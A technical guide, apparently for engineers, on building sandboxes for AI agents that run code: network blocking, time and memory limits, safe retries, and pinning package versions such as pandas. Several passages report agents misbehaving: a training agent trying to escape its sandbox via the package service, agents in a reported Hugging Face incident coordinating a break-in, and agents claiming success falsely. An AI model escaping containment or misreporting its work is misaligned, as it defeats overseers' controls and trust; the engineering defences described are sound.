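In all of these tests, models were asked to attack something and ran without the safeguards of the public products. An agent that adds up orders has no comparable reason to look for other people's servers, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the mistake about the network could happen anywhere, and the shop's developers could also wrongly believe that their sandbox was closed because a colleague or supplier told them so or because they read it in the prompt.

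### What a blocked request should look like

Closing the network creates a reliability problem, because a model may not understand why its program failed. Suppose the owner asks for gross sales in euros, and the model adds these lines to gross.py:

```python
import requests

try:
    reply = requests.get("https://rates.example.com/eur", timeout=10)
    rate = reply.json()["rate"]
except Exception:
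    rate = 1
print(gross * rate)
```

If the sandbox blocks the request for the exchange rate, the program uses a rate of 1 and prints 200, which is the amount in the original currency. The exit code is 0 and standard error is empty, so neither shows the owner that the conversion failed.

Even when a program does report the failure, the message can mislead. What the model sees depends on how the sandbox blocks the request:

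| What the sandbox does | What the program gets | What the model may conclude |
| - | - | - |
| Discards the traffic silently | A timeout | The server is slow or dead, so try again |
| Refuses the name lookup | "Name or service not known" | The address contains a mistake |
| Returns a "403 Forbidden" error | The same error that websites use | The website wants a login |
| Returns an empty page marked as successful | No data and no error | There is nothing to find |

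Returning an empty page is the worst of these ways to block a request, because the program can't detect the problem. Silently discarding the request wastes time, as the model may lengthen the timeout and run the program again. An immediate refusal is better, provided it makes clear that the sandbox, not the website, blocked the request.

The program may not pass on the proxy's explanation for blocking a connection. When a proxy refuses an encrypted connection, Python's standard web code reports the error number and a short phrase but drops any longer message. A team can't count on the provider to explain the block either. Anthropic lists error codes for timeouts, rate limits and oversized output in its code execution tool, but none for a blocked connection, so the model has to interpret whatever the program prints.

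A team that runs its own harness can solve this by taking the refusals from the proxy's records and adding them to the result. For the euro program, the result might look like this:

```json
{
  "stdout": "200",
  "stderr": "",
  "return_code": 0,
  "blocked_requests": [
    {
      "host": "rates.example.com",
      "reason": "Sandbox policy blocks this host. The request never reached the server.",
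      "retry": false,
      "next_step": "Tell the user that the exchange rate is unavailable."
    }
  ]
}
```

The proxy's entry is evidence that the 200 may be wrong, even though the program hid the error. It also clears up the confusion over redirects by identifying the host that the proxy actually blocked. A container with no network has no proxy to keep these records, so the harness should describe the policy to the model before the model writes any code.

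The "next_step" field gives the model an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI's technical report describes a training task in May 2026 in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. The sandbox blocked the internet, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended that. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to get out of the sandbox through the package service. The attempt failed, but the task was office work much like the shop's, not a hacking exercise.

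The same pattern appeared on a larger scale in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the security test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The figures don't prove that a clearer way to stop would have prevented the break-in, since these were also the hardest tasks and the agents involved had very large reasoning budgets. OpenAI considered it plausible enough to change its training, which now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

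An agent may reasonably ask for a new allowlist entry, but a person or a rule in the application should decide whether to add it, because prompt injection could have caused the request.

Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the sandbox is misconfigured and allows internet access. The statement would then be false, and a model that believed it might mistake a real server for a simulated one. For the shop, the prompt could tell the agent to use only the files in its folder, to stay off the network, and to say what is missing if it needs outside data.

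## How much time and memory should the code get?

gross.py reads three amounts and should finish within a few seconds, most of which Python spends loading pandas. Another program for the same shop might contain a loop that never ends, or load ten years of orders into memory at once. Without limits, one such program can slow down a machine that many customers share. But a limit that is too tight stops programs that would have produced the right answer.

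### Four clocks

Processor time is the total time that processors spend working on a program. A program waiting for a reply uses almost none, while one that keeps four processors busy uses four seconds every second. Google's Sandbox2, a tool for confining programs on Linux, lets developers cap processor time separately, and the example in its guide sets the cap at 300 seconds. This cap will stop a calculation that runs forever, but never a program that is waiting for a password, because waiting uses almost no processor time.

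Wall-clock time is the time a run takes from start to finish. Limiting it catches a program that is stuck waiting. But wall-clock time also depends on how busy the machine is, so the same program can finish within the limit on one run and exceed it on another.

Time per tool call covers everything the model requested in that call, which may be several programs in a row. Time for the whole task also includes the periods when the model is generating text, which can be long. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured coding agents working in containers and found that the model accounted for 40–45% of the total time.

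Anthropic's code execution tool has separate limits for a piece of code and for a tool call. In its newer versions, Claude can run Python in cells, blocks of code that share one interpreter and its variables, and each cell has 90 seconds of wall-clock time. A cell that takes longer returns an ordinary result with a non-zero "return_code" and the message "detection_timeout" in its output. If the tool call as a whole takes too long, Anthropic returns an error instead, with no fields for output or exit code:

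```json
{
  "type": "bash_code_execution_tool_result_error",
  "error_code": "execution_time_exceeded"
}
```

A team that counts timeouts by looking only for this error will miss every slow cell.

The latest version of the tool, from May 2026, changes only the tool's description, which now includes the 90-second limit so that Claude can divide long work into shorter cells. This is an easy improvement, but models vary in how well they manage time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents by telling them to work on tasks for a stated period. GPT-6 Astra typically missed the target by a factor of 1.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. The periods ran from about a minute to 60 hours and covered whole tasks, so the results don't show how well a model can fit a calculation into 90 seconds, but they are still a good reason to enforce every limit outside the model.

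An agent that reaches its whole-task limit should still leave usable output. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, stops each run after five hours and scores whatever files are in the output folder. The 3.8% of runs that reached the limit scored 20.7 out of 100 on average, against 33.2 for the others. Harder tasks reached the limit more often, which explains part of the gap. *OPAL* (2026), a system in which agents shorten mathematical proofs, limits the number of turns and warns the agent once, at 80% of the budget, to get its work into a state that compiles. A similar warning could prompt the shop's agent to save a partial report before its time runs out.

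### How to stop a program

A shell command may start Python, which may start four worker processes to share a calculation. If the harness kills only the shell, the workers can keep using memory and writing to files after the model has received a message that the run is over.

Linux lets a harness signal a whole process group, a set of related processes, at once. OpenDev, a coding agent that Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes, stops its background tasks in two steps. It sends the group SIGTERM, a request to stop that gives programs a chance to save their work. If the task is still running five seconds later, it sends SIGKILL, which no program can ignore. For gross.py on Linux, a harness could do this as follows:

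```python
import os, signal, subprocess, time

with open("out.txt", "wb") as out, open("err.txt", "wb") as err:
    run = subprocess.Popen(
        ["python", "-u", "gross.py"],
        stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL, stdout=out, stderr=err,
        start_new_session=True,
    )
    timed_out = False
    try:
        run.wait(timeout=60)
    except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
        timed_out = True
        os.killpg(run.pid, signal.SIGTERM)
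        time.sleep(5)
        os.killpg(run.pid, signal.SIGKILL)
        run.wait()
```

The setting "start_new_session" puts the program in its own process group, so the harness can kill that group without killing itself. The option "-u" makes Python write its output immediately, so the partial output is still in out.txt after a forced stop and may show the model how far the program got. Without "-u", Python holds printed text in memory when the output goes to a file, and a forced stop destroys that text.

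A process can leave its process group, so if the code runs in a container, it is safer to stop the container than to kill the group. Forcibly killing the "docker run" command ends only Docker's client program, and the container keeps running until someone issues "docker kill".

Harnesses differ a lot in what they do when time runs out. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, tested eight of them on Linux:

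| Harness | Limit for one command | What happens then |
| - | - | - |
| Claude Code | 120 seconds | The command moves to the background |
| Codex CLI | 10 seconds | The tool call returns |
| Gemini CLI | 300 seconds without activity | SIGTERM |
| OpenCode | 120 seconds | SIGTERM |
| mini-SWE-agent | 30 seconds | SIGKILL |
| Goose, Aider, Terminus 2 | None | The command continues |

The harness needs to tell the model which of these happened. In a separate test on Windows, Codex CLI killed a 100-second program after 10 to 14 seconds, and the agent reported that the program was "still running". In Claude Code, a sub-agent (a second agent that handles part of the job) started a 150-second program in the background. The harness killed the program within seconds, when the sub-agent finished, and gave no notice. In the shop's case, it would be useful for the harness to report that after 60 seconds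 it stopped gross.py and everything the script had started, that the output is partial, and that any files may be incomplete.

### Servers and other long-running programs

A web server is supposed to run until someone stops it, so a fixed time limit will always kill it, as happened in the first version of OpenDev. Bui changed the harness to compare each command with 16 patterns typical of servers and move any match to the background. The agent can read the last 100 lines of the server's output at any time and stop the server when it is no longer needed.

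OpenDev stops other commands after 60 seconds without output or 600 seconds in total. The 60-second idle limit works well for software builds, which print progress as they run, but less well for data analysis, where a program like gross.py prints nothing until the end. The limit would stop a 70-second calculation ten seconds before it printed its answer. A team can keep the idle limit and ask the model to write code that prints progress, or it can rely on the total limit alone.

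Some harnesses return control to the model without killing the command. In the shell tool that *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) describes, exit code -1 means that the command has passed a soft time limit and is still running. The agent can then fetch more output, send input to the program, or interrupt it and start again with a longer limit. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a shell tool in which the model sets a limit for each command, because the commands in one set of tests took anywhere from a second to several minutes. Letting the model set the limit is reasonable as long as the harness enforces a maximum. The harness also has to end any processes still running in the background when the task finishes, or forgotten servers will accumulate.

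### Commands that wait for an answer

Many command-line programs print a question, such as whether to delete some files, and wait for a typed reply. When an agent runs one, nobody is there to type it. If the harness has closed the program's input, the program immediately reaches the end of the input and usually either aborts or uses a default answer. If the input is open, the program waits until the time limit.

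Yang and colleagues published the first measurement of this problem in November 2026. They call it a failure of the "return assumption", the belief that every tool call comes back in reasonable time with the requested action done. They collected 158 commands that prompt for input, ran each one three times under different kinds of input, and checked afterwards whether the action had happened. Two of the conditions compare like this:

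| Outcome | Closed input (156 commands) | Unattended terminal (125 commands) |
| - | - | - |
| Waits until stopped | 14 | 123 |
| Fails with a non-zero exit code | 81 | 0 |
| Returns 0 without doing the action | 18 | 0 |
| Acts without the confirmation | 12 | 0 |
| Works normally | 31 | 2 |

Closing the input avoids most of the waiting, and in about half the cases the command reports that it failed. But 18 commands, or 11.5%, failed silently. For example, "docker system prune", which clears unused Docker data, removed nothing and returned 0. Another 12 went ahead without the answer they normally need. A tool for creating login keys, for instance, made one with an empty passphrase. Seven of the eight harnesses close the input of a plain command when no terminal is attached, so most teams will get these failures.

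The 11.5% is a share of commands that the researchers chose because they prompt for input. Waiting is much rarer in ordinary use. In 89,047 public records of agents at work, containing more than two million shell commands, Yang and colleagues found 1,345 calls that were waiting for input, or well under one in a thousand. A prompt to confirm downloading the package manager pnpm caused 339 of the waits, and the version-control program git caused 127, mostly through prompts for things like passwords and user names.

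The researchers also examined three months of work by six professional developers, whose agents made 52,953 shell calls. Only 81 of those calls hit a time limit, and a third of these were loops that the agent had written to wait for something, such as a build. The agents issued another 2,910 commands to check whether a process was still running. They would not need many of these loops and checks if the harness reported when a background process ended.

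The repair, also called RECEIPT, keeps the input open and reads from the kernel, ten times a second, which system call each part of the program is in and what that call is waiting for. If the program has waited on its own input for a full second, with no output and almost no processor use, RECEIPT treats it as waiting for an answer. It stops the program and gives the model the program's name, the last line of output (usually the question), and a warning that earlier effects are unverified. The model can then run the command again with the answer included.

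RECEIPT detected 85% of 120 waiting commands and raised no false alarm on 119 others. A simpler rule, which stopped any command after one second of silence, killed 82 of those 119.

To see whether this helps agents, the researchers wrote tasks in which a question stands between the agent and the result. Five models attempted 15 such tasks three times each, for 225 runs per condition:

| Condition | Tasks completed | False successes | Tokens (millions) |
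| - | - | - | - |
| Closed input | 153 | 34 | 4.4 |
| Unattended terminal | 158 | 28 | 10.4 |
| RECEIPT | 176 | 9 | 7.9 |

A false success is a run in which the agent claimed to have finished but had not. Tokens are the units of text that models process and providers charge for. RECEIPT used 24% fewer tokens than the terminal but 80% more than closed input, so a team that currently closes the input would pay more for the extra reliability.

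Most of the benefit may come from the explanation. When detection and interruption stayed the same but the model received only a one-line notice, agents completed 161 tasks with 20 false successes. With the full message and otherwise identical connections, they completed 174 tasks with 8 false successes. Telling the model to check its work was less effective, raising one model's completed runs with closed input from 33 to 35 out of 45.

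The effect in production could be smaller. The five models are old and relatively weak by current standards, and stronger ones may know more of the options that suppress questions. The researchers also designed every task around a question that matters. They examined 28 tasks with recurring waits from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of command-line work, and found no confirmation question guarding the requested action in any of them.

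The shop's agent mostly runs Python, where closed input is safe. If the model's code asked the user to type a file name, Python would raise an exception because the input is closed, and the program would exit with code 1. Agents that manage servers or delete files would benefit more from something like RECEIPT.

### Why a retry can charge a customer twice

If gross.py times out, the harness can run it again, because it only reads a file and prints a number. Now suppose the owner asks the agent to pay the refund of 50 through a payment service. The program sends the request, the service is slow, and the harness kills the program after 60 seconds, which doesn't cancel the request.

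Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) explain in *RetryBench* that a call that timed out may have failed, may still be in progress, or may have finished without the result being visible yet. If the call pays a customer, a retry is correct in the first case but pays the customer twice in the other two. They consider a retry justified only if there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later, or if the service guarantees that repeating the request will have no further effect.

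Checking whether a request went through before retrying it often prevents duplicates, but it is less reliable while the request is still on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services for payments, email and similar jobs, in 25,930 episodes. When a request had gone through but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models looked up the result before retrying and created a duplicate in only 0.5% of cases. When the request was still on its way, the same models created duplicates in 56% of cases, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again.

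Li proves that better checking can't solve this. A request may be lost, or it may be due to arrive in an hour, and every check gives the same answer in both cases until it arrives. An agent that eventually retries a lost request will therefore also retry a late one if the delay is long enough.

Waiting works if the longest possible delay is short and known. In Li's simulation, requests that landed after 90 seconds caused almost no duplicates if the harness waited two minutes before checking. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of episodes.

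The better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to the request. If the service receives a second request with the same key, it returns the original outcome and does nothing else. When every simulated service accepted these keys, the share of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late-arriving requests that agents retried under the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second.

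The label on an invalid key can also affect whether a model uses the right one. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra, invalid one. The model used the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labeled "Alternative key string". Two larger models got all 40 right with either label, but for something as serious as a payment, the harness should attach the key itself.

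*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives a formula for computing the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a time interval. The harness should compute the key once and save it, because a retry in the next interval would otherwise get a new key. This is easiest if payments go through a separate tool rather than generated code.

Engineers should also be careful with automatic retries in the harness. A common default silently repeats failed calls up to three times. It reduced the share of Li's episodes with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%. The agents rarely noticed their own duplicates, and they reported success in 90% of the episodes that contained one.

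Local files can have the same problem. If a program adds today's total to a running list and the harness then kills it, a second run will add the total again. To prevent this, the harness can give each attempt a fresh output folder and discard the folder if the attempt fails.

### What happens when memory runs out

When a container reaches its hard memory limit and the kernel can't free any space, the kernel kills a process inside it. The killed program can't print an error first, so standard error is often empty. The exit code is usually 137, which is 128 plus 9, the number of the SIGKILL signal. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on speeding up programs, records exit code 137 as an out-of-memory error and counts it as the agent's failure.

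In production, exit code 137 is ambiguous because a container can return it after running out of memory or after the harness kills it for taking too long. The harness can check whether it sent the kill signal, and Docker records whether the container ran out of memory. Given the cause, the model can write a faster program after a timeout, or one that reads the file in pieces after a memory failure.

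When code runs out of memory, the kernel sometimes kills only a worker process and the main program continues. The program might then add up only three quarters of the orders and print a total that looks normal. The Linux setting "memory.oom.group" makes the kernel kill all the processes together, so the failure is obvious.

The Docker command for gross.py had no memory limit. These options add one:

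```bash
--memory 2g --memory-swap 2g --cpus 1 --pids-limit 100
```

Setting the first two options to the same value turns off swap, the use of disk space as slow extra memory. *OPAL* does the same, so that the kernel kills a runaway build inside its container before it slows down the host. The other options limit the program to one processor's worth of time and 100 processes. Disk space also needs a limit if the program can write files. Anthropic's container has 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk and one processor.

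The sandbox may not enforce the memory limit in its settings. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on managing computing workloads, gave each container 8 GiB but found that memory use could exceed this because the system only recorded the limit. The benchmark also states the allocation in the model's prompt. A team that does this has to update the prompt whenever it changes the container's allocation, or the model will plan for memory it doesn't have.

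### Guaranteed memory and the hard limit

Choosing a single figure for memory is difficult because agents' memory use spikes briefly. Zheng and colleagues recorded 144 runs of coding tasks. Memory use stayed near 185 MB most of the time but jumped, typically for a second or two, when the agent ran tests or installed packages. In the most extreme task, it averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times as much. Reserving the peak for every container would leave over 90% of the memory idle, while a limit near the average would kill runs during the spikes.

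In these tests the harness was inside the container, so running out of memory could also destroy the agent's conversation. If the harness is outside the container, a team loses only the run.

Container systems allow two memory settings instead of a single figure. The guaranteed allocation is memory reserved for a container, and the hard limit is the usage at which the kernel starts killing its processes. A container with 1 GB guaranteed and a 3 GB limit can borrow spare memory from the host during a burst, but this only works if too many containers don't burst at once. On a machine with 128 GB, 100 such containers using their full guarantee leave 28 GB spare, enough for 14 of them to reach their limit at the same time.

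Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on how much resource limits matter. The company had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Its system used each task's recommended resources as both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit, so a momentary spike in usage was enough to kill a container. The leaderboard used a provider that tolerated such spikes.

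Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six configurations, from that strict setting to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict setting to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit.

Scores, by contrast, changed no more than chance would explain up to three times the recommended resources, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, scores rose faster than errors fell, and with no limit they were 6 percentage points higher than under the strict setting. The additional memory let the model use approaches that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages, and under tight limits the container ran out of memory before they had written any code. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and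 needed much less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which tests how well models fix faults in real software projects. Across 227 problems with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw changes in the same direction with several Claude models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

For benchmarks, Anthropic recommends stating the guaranteed resources and the hard limit separately, with enough room between them to absorb spikes but not enough to make the test easier. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, that meant a limit of three times the recommended resources. A product team doesn't need to keep the task hard, so if more memory lets the agent answer more questions, the only argument against it is the cost.

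Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose settings that didn't affect the results. They also gave every task the same eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors come from models refusing a task or exceeding their output limit.

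### Choosing the numbers

Time limits can distort results as much as memory limits do. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that some time limits were too short even for the known correct solution. After repairs, timeouts still accounted for more than half of all failed attempts. Two harnesses running GPT-5.4 scored 20 percentage points apart under the standard limit, mainly because one was faster, and the gap disappeared when both had more time.

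Where a limit was too tight, Buchanan and colleagues generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what the correct solution needed. A team can set limits the same way using its own examples, but 1.5 is probably low for production. A model's program may be slower than a carefully written one, and customers' files may be larger than the test files.

Small failure rates add up over a long task. Suppose 5% of runs exceed the limit and a task needs 20 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 20 stay within the limit is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so 64% of tasks lose at least one run. Reducing that share to 5% would require a limit that only about one run in 390 exceeds.

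Real runs are not fully independent. If orders.csv is enormous, every program that loads it may fail, so the failures will be concentrated in fewer tasks than calculated. The model can also often recover from a failed run by writing a program that uses less time or memory. But if no correct program could run within the limits, the model will keep rewriting code that was right the first time.

Limits of 60 seconds and 2 GB would be a generous start for the shop. The team should then check whether the runs that hit either limit would have finished correctly with more time or memory.

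## Which packages should be installed, and in which versions?

gross.py starts by importing pandas, so someone has to put pandas in the sandbox before the program runs. The version matters as well. Code that correctly prints 200 with pandas 2 can print 150 with pandas 3, and both runs end with exit code 0.

A team can build an image that already contains every package, install packages in each new sandbox before the agent starts, or let the agent install them as it works.

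| When packages arrive | Speed | Repeatability | Exposure |
| - | - | - | - |
| In a fixed image | No waiting during a run | The same versions every time, until someone rebuilds the image | No downloads during a run |
| Before the agent starts | Each new sandbox waits for the installation | Good with pinned versions | Downloads during setup only, from a list the developer wrote |
| During the agent's work | The agent spends turns installing and repairing | Two runs can get different versions | The model chooses the packages, and the sandbox needs a network |

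Anthropic's offline container is a fixed image. The tool's configuration has only two fields, a tool version and a fixed name, and neither lets the developer choose a version of pandas.

OpenAI's hosted sandboxes install packages before the agent starts, from a list in the developer's request. The developer can also add setup commands, and if one of them returns a non-zero exit code, the agent doesn't start. A team can use this to check the version:

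```json
"packages": {"python": ["pandas==2.2.3"]},
"setup_commands": [
  {"command": "python -c \"import pandas; assert pandas.__version__ == '2.2.3'\""}
]
```

If the sandbox installs the wrong version of pandas, the session fails during setup. A developer who wants a custom image has to host the sandbox themselves.

Cloudflare's sandboxes allow all three approaches. Developers can customise the image, and code can install Python, Node.js and system packages at any time because outbound connections are open.

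The best argument for letting agents install packages as they work is that nobody can predict what some agents will need. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* used one shared image of about 1.1 GB for every task and let the model install whatever else it needed, whereas separate images for thousands of software tasks can take up to 6 TB. But installations can fail. In one of the paper's examples, a model given a chemistry question installed the RDKit package, which failed to import because it conflicted with the installed version of NumPy, a package for numerical work. The model switched to a Java tool and had it running by its eighteenth turn. Large installations can also exhaust a container's memory before work on the task begins.

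A fixed image is the obvious choice for the shop because most questions about orders need only pandas and a charting library. An agent with less predictable work needs a way to add packages without unrestricted network access.

### Install first, then cut the network

*CodeAlchemy* had this problem on a large scale. It produced records of running programs in 14 languages, and the 1.3 million files it kept used 5,430 different libraries. Its method has two stages, setup and execution:

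1. The sandbox gets network access through a proxy that forwards traffic only to package registries, the public servers that distribute packages, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The proxy looks up their addresses in advance and blocks every other destination.
2. A package manager, such as pip for Python, installs what the file needs. The downloads go into temporary folders in memory, where the program can use them later.
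3. The system kills every process left over from the installation.
4. It creates a new network namespace, which is a separate set of network connections, with no route to the outside.
5. The generated code runs there with up to 30 GB of memory, 30 processes and 30 seconds of processor time. Results leave only through standard output and standard error.

Killing the old processes matters because installing a package can run its author's code, which could leave a process running. Unless killed, that process would keep the network connections it started with while the main program handled private data.

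Setup is safer than running with an open network, but some registries accept uploads as well as downloads, so data could still leave the sandbox. A team with customers' data should therefore copy it in only after step 4. For example, orders.csv doesn't need to be in the sandbox while pip installs pandas.

Reinstalling packages for every run is slow. If many requests need the same ones, the team can save the result of the setup stage as an image and start later sandboxes from it.

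### Pinned versions, lock files and hashes

If you install "pandas" without specifying a version, you get whichever version is newest that day. Writing "pandas==2.2.3" fixes the pandas version, but pandas depends on other packages, including NumPy, and their versions can still change. A lock file lists every package in the installation, direct or indirect, with its exact version. It usually also includes a hash of each package file, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so that the installer can reject a file that has changed.

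Images have the same weakness. A name such as "python:3.12-slim" is a label, and its publisher can attach the label to a new image next month. A digest is a hash of the image itself, so it always refers to the same contents. A Dockerfile, the recipe for building an image, can use both kinds of protection:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.12-slim@sha256:<digest>
COPY requirements.txt .
RUN pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt
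```

With "--require-hashes", pip refuses to install any package, including indirect dependencies, that has no matching hash in requirements.txt. The team should store the built image and start sandboxes from it by digest, because rebuilding from the same recipe can still produce a different image if the recipe also installs system packages.

Pinning also improves security. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration by researchers at SafeDep, a security company. They showed that a script could pass review while depending on an unpinned package that was harmless or didn't exist yet. If an attacker later publishes a malicious version, the next run installs it, even if the script hasn't changed. The paper concludes that pins and lock files would prevent this attack with almost no effort from the script's author.

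Pinned package versions have to be updated, or the image will keep old security flaws. Rebuilding the image on a schedule is better than rebuilding it automatically each time a sandbox starts, because the team can compare the new image with the old one before any agent uses it.

### Four kinds of library failure

Some library problems stop the program at once, and others leave no trace:

| Problem | What the program does | Exit code |
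| - | - | - |
| The package is missing | Stops with "ModuleNotFoundError" | 1 |
| The import name differs from the package name | Stops in the same way, but the error suggests the wrong package to install | 1 |
| A function no longer exists | Stops when it reaches the call, often with "AttributeError" | 1 |
| The same call behaves differently | Carries on with a different result | 0 |

Upgrading one package can leave another missing. pandas 2 installed pytz, a time-zone package, as a dependency, but version 3 does not, according to the pandas release notes, *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026). A program that imports pytz but relied on pandas to install it will fail after the upgrade. The error message is clear, and a model can usually fix the program by switching to Python's built-in time-zone module.

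A package's import name can differ from its name on PyPI. For example, "import yaml" loads a package that PyPI lists as PyYAML. If the package is missing, the error message includes only "yaml", so a harness that automatically installs whatever name appears in the error may install the wrong package. The harness should use a table that maps import names to package names and refuse names that aren't in it.

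Removed functions usually cause obvious errors too. Version 2 of pandas removed "DataFrame.append", which older programs used to add rows to a table, and calling it now raises an exception. However, the failing line may not run until later. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that added a storage package to a live web service without checking whether the hosting platform supported it. The package needed a feature that the platform lacked, so the service crashed and the developers had to roll it back. Over 65% of the paper's 547 confirmed coding-agent incidents arose in bug fixing and in setup or configuration. Running the code in the same image as production would expose such mismatches earlier.

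### The same code with two totals

Suppose the model removes refunds by changing the table instead of using gross.py's method:

```python
import pandas as pd

orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
orders["amount"][orders["amount"] < 0] = 0
print(orders["amount"].sum())
```

The fourth line selects the amount column, then selects its negative values and sets them to zero. Selecting twice in a row is called chained indexing, and assigning a value this way is called chained assignment. In pandas 2, the selected column normally shares its memory with the table, so changing one changes the other. The amounts become 120, 80 and 0, and the program prints 200.

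In pandas 3, a selected column always behaves as a copy, so the fourth line changes a temporary copy that Python then discards. The table still contains -50, and the program prints 150 and exits with code 0.

pandas' own documents confirm the change. The release notes for 3.0.0, dated 21 January 2026, explain that chained assignment "will stop working". pandas' *Migration Guides* show an assignment of the same form changing a table under the old rules and recommend ".loc", which makes the selection and the change in one step. Even the old behaviour wasn't dependable. pandas' announcement of version 3 calls it "unpredictable", and selecting the negative rows first and the column second left the table unchanged in pandas 2 as well.

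pandas 2 had a SettingWithCopyWarning for doubtful assignments. Version 3 removes it because, according to the release notes, chained assignment now consistently fails. The migration guide shows that the program above produces a new warning, ChainedAssignmentError. Despite its name, this is only a warning, so the text goes to standard error and the program continues.

A slightly different program gets no warning at all:

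| How the code removes refunds | Total in pandas 2 | Total in pandas 3 | Warning in pandas 3 |
| - | - | - | - |
| `orders["amount"][orders["amount"] < 0] = 0` | 200 | 150 | ChainedAssignmentError |
| `amount = orders["amount"]`, then `amount[amount < 0] = 0` | 200 | 150 | None |
| `orders.loc[orders["amount"] < 0, "amount"] = 0` | 200 | 200 | None |
| `orders["amount"].clip(lower=0)`, as in gross.py | 200 | 200 | None |

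In the second row, the code gives the column its own name, "amount", before changing it. This is correct in pandas 3 if the program then uses "amount". The total is wrong only because the program uses "orders" instead, and pandas can't determine which one the shop owner meant. CodeCut, a programming blog, likewise shows that pandas 3 gives no warning when code edits a filtered table stored under its own name.

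Programs can also hide the warning in the first row. datapythonista's *What's new in pandas 3* observes that many users dealt with the old copy warning by switching off all warnings, often on advice from a website or a chatbot. Models may well have learned the same habit, and that line suppresses the new warning too. A harness can make the failure visible by adding these lines before the model's code:

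```python
import warnings
import pandas as pd

warnings.simplefilter("error", pd.errors.ChainedAssignmentError)
```

The warning then becomes an exception and stops the program, unless the model's code switches warnings off again. This does not help with the second row.

Staying on pandas 2 isn't safe for every program either. Suppose the model writes a program for pandas 3 that calculates gross and net sales. The program assigns the column to "amount", sets the negative values in "amount" to zero, and then adds up "amount" for gross sales and "orders" for net sales. pandas 3 gives the correct totals, 200 and 150. In pandas 2, changing "amount" also changes the table, so both totals are 200.

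Other changes in pandas 3 can cause similar problems. Dates converted to integers can come out 1,000 times smaller, because pandas now usually stores them in microseconds instead of nanoseconds. Checking for the type "object" no longer finds text columns, because text now has its own type. Version 3.1 changed some of the date rules again, so pinning only the major version is not enough.

### Does it help to tell the model the version?

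The original *GitChameleon* (2024) gave models 116 Python problems, each tied to a particular library version, and ran their answers against tests. GPT-4o solved 39.9% of the problems within ten attempts, according to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026).

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 328 problems from 26 libraries. It told each model which library version to use and ran the answer with exactly that version. The best models of the time solved 48–51% of the problems at the first attempt. One model, asked to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the charting package seaborn, used an argument that this version had replaced with two others.

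GPT-4.1-mini's score on the hidden tests rose from 44% to 68% when it received the error from a simple test and could try again. Agents also did much better with a sandbox that contained the right packages. These results are encouraging for any agent that runs its own code, but most problems in the set involved changed arguments or attributes. Changes in what a function does were the rarest kind, and they can produce a wrong result, such as the total of 150, without the error message that would let a model correct "append".

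Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 29 versions of three scientific Python libraries. Even these two scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on stable ones, and most models did worst on the latest releases. Adding a comment with the required version did not measurably help any model family, but adding a description of the function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

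Some of that gain is probably unrelated to versions, because the description also explained what the missing call was supposed to do. The researchers also tested models without tools or extended reasoning. An agent can look up documentation, but as they point out, it does so only if it detects a gap in its knowledge. If a model has learned that chained assignment works, nothing prompts it to check.

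A team should still give the model a list of packages and versions, since this prevents attempts to import packages that aren't installed. The harness should generate the list from the image, for instance with "pip list", because a list written by hand will be wrong after the next rebuild. For the few changes that could alter results without raising an error, the prompt should also state the rule. For the shop, it could include: "This sandbox has pandas 3. Change values in a table with .loc. Editing a selected column does not change the table."

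### Testing an upgrade

The pandas project advises users to move to version 2.3, fix every warning, and then upgrade to version 3. That works for a program that a company keeps, but for an agent, a team can instead save typical requests and programs and run them on both the old image and the new one.

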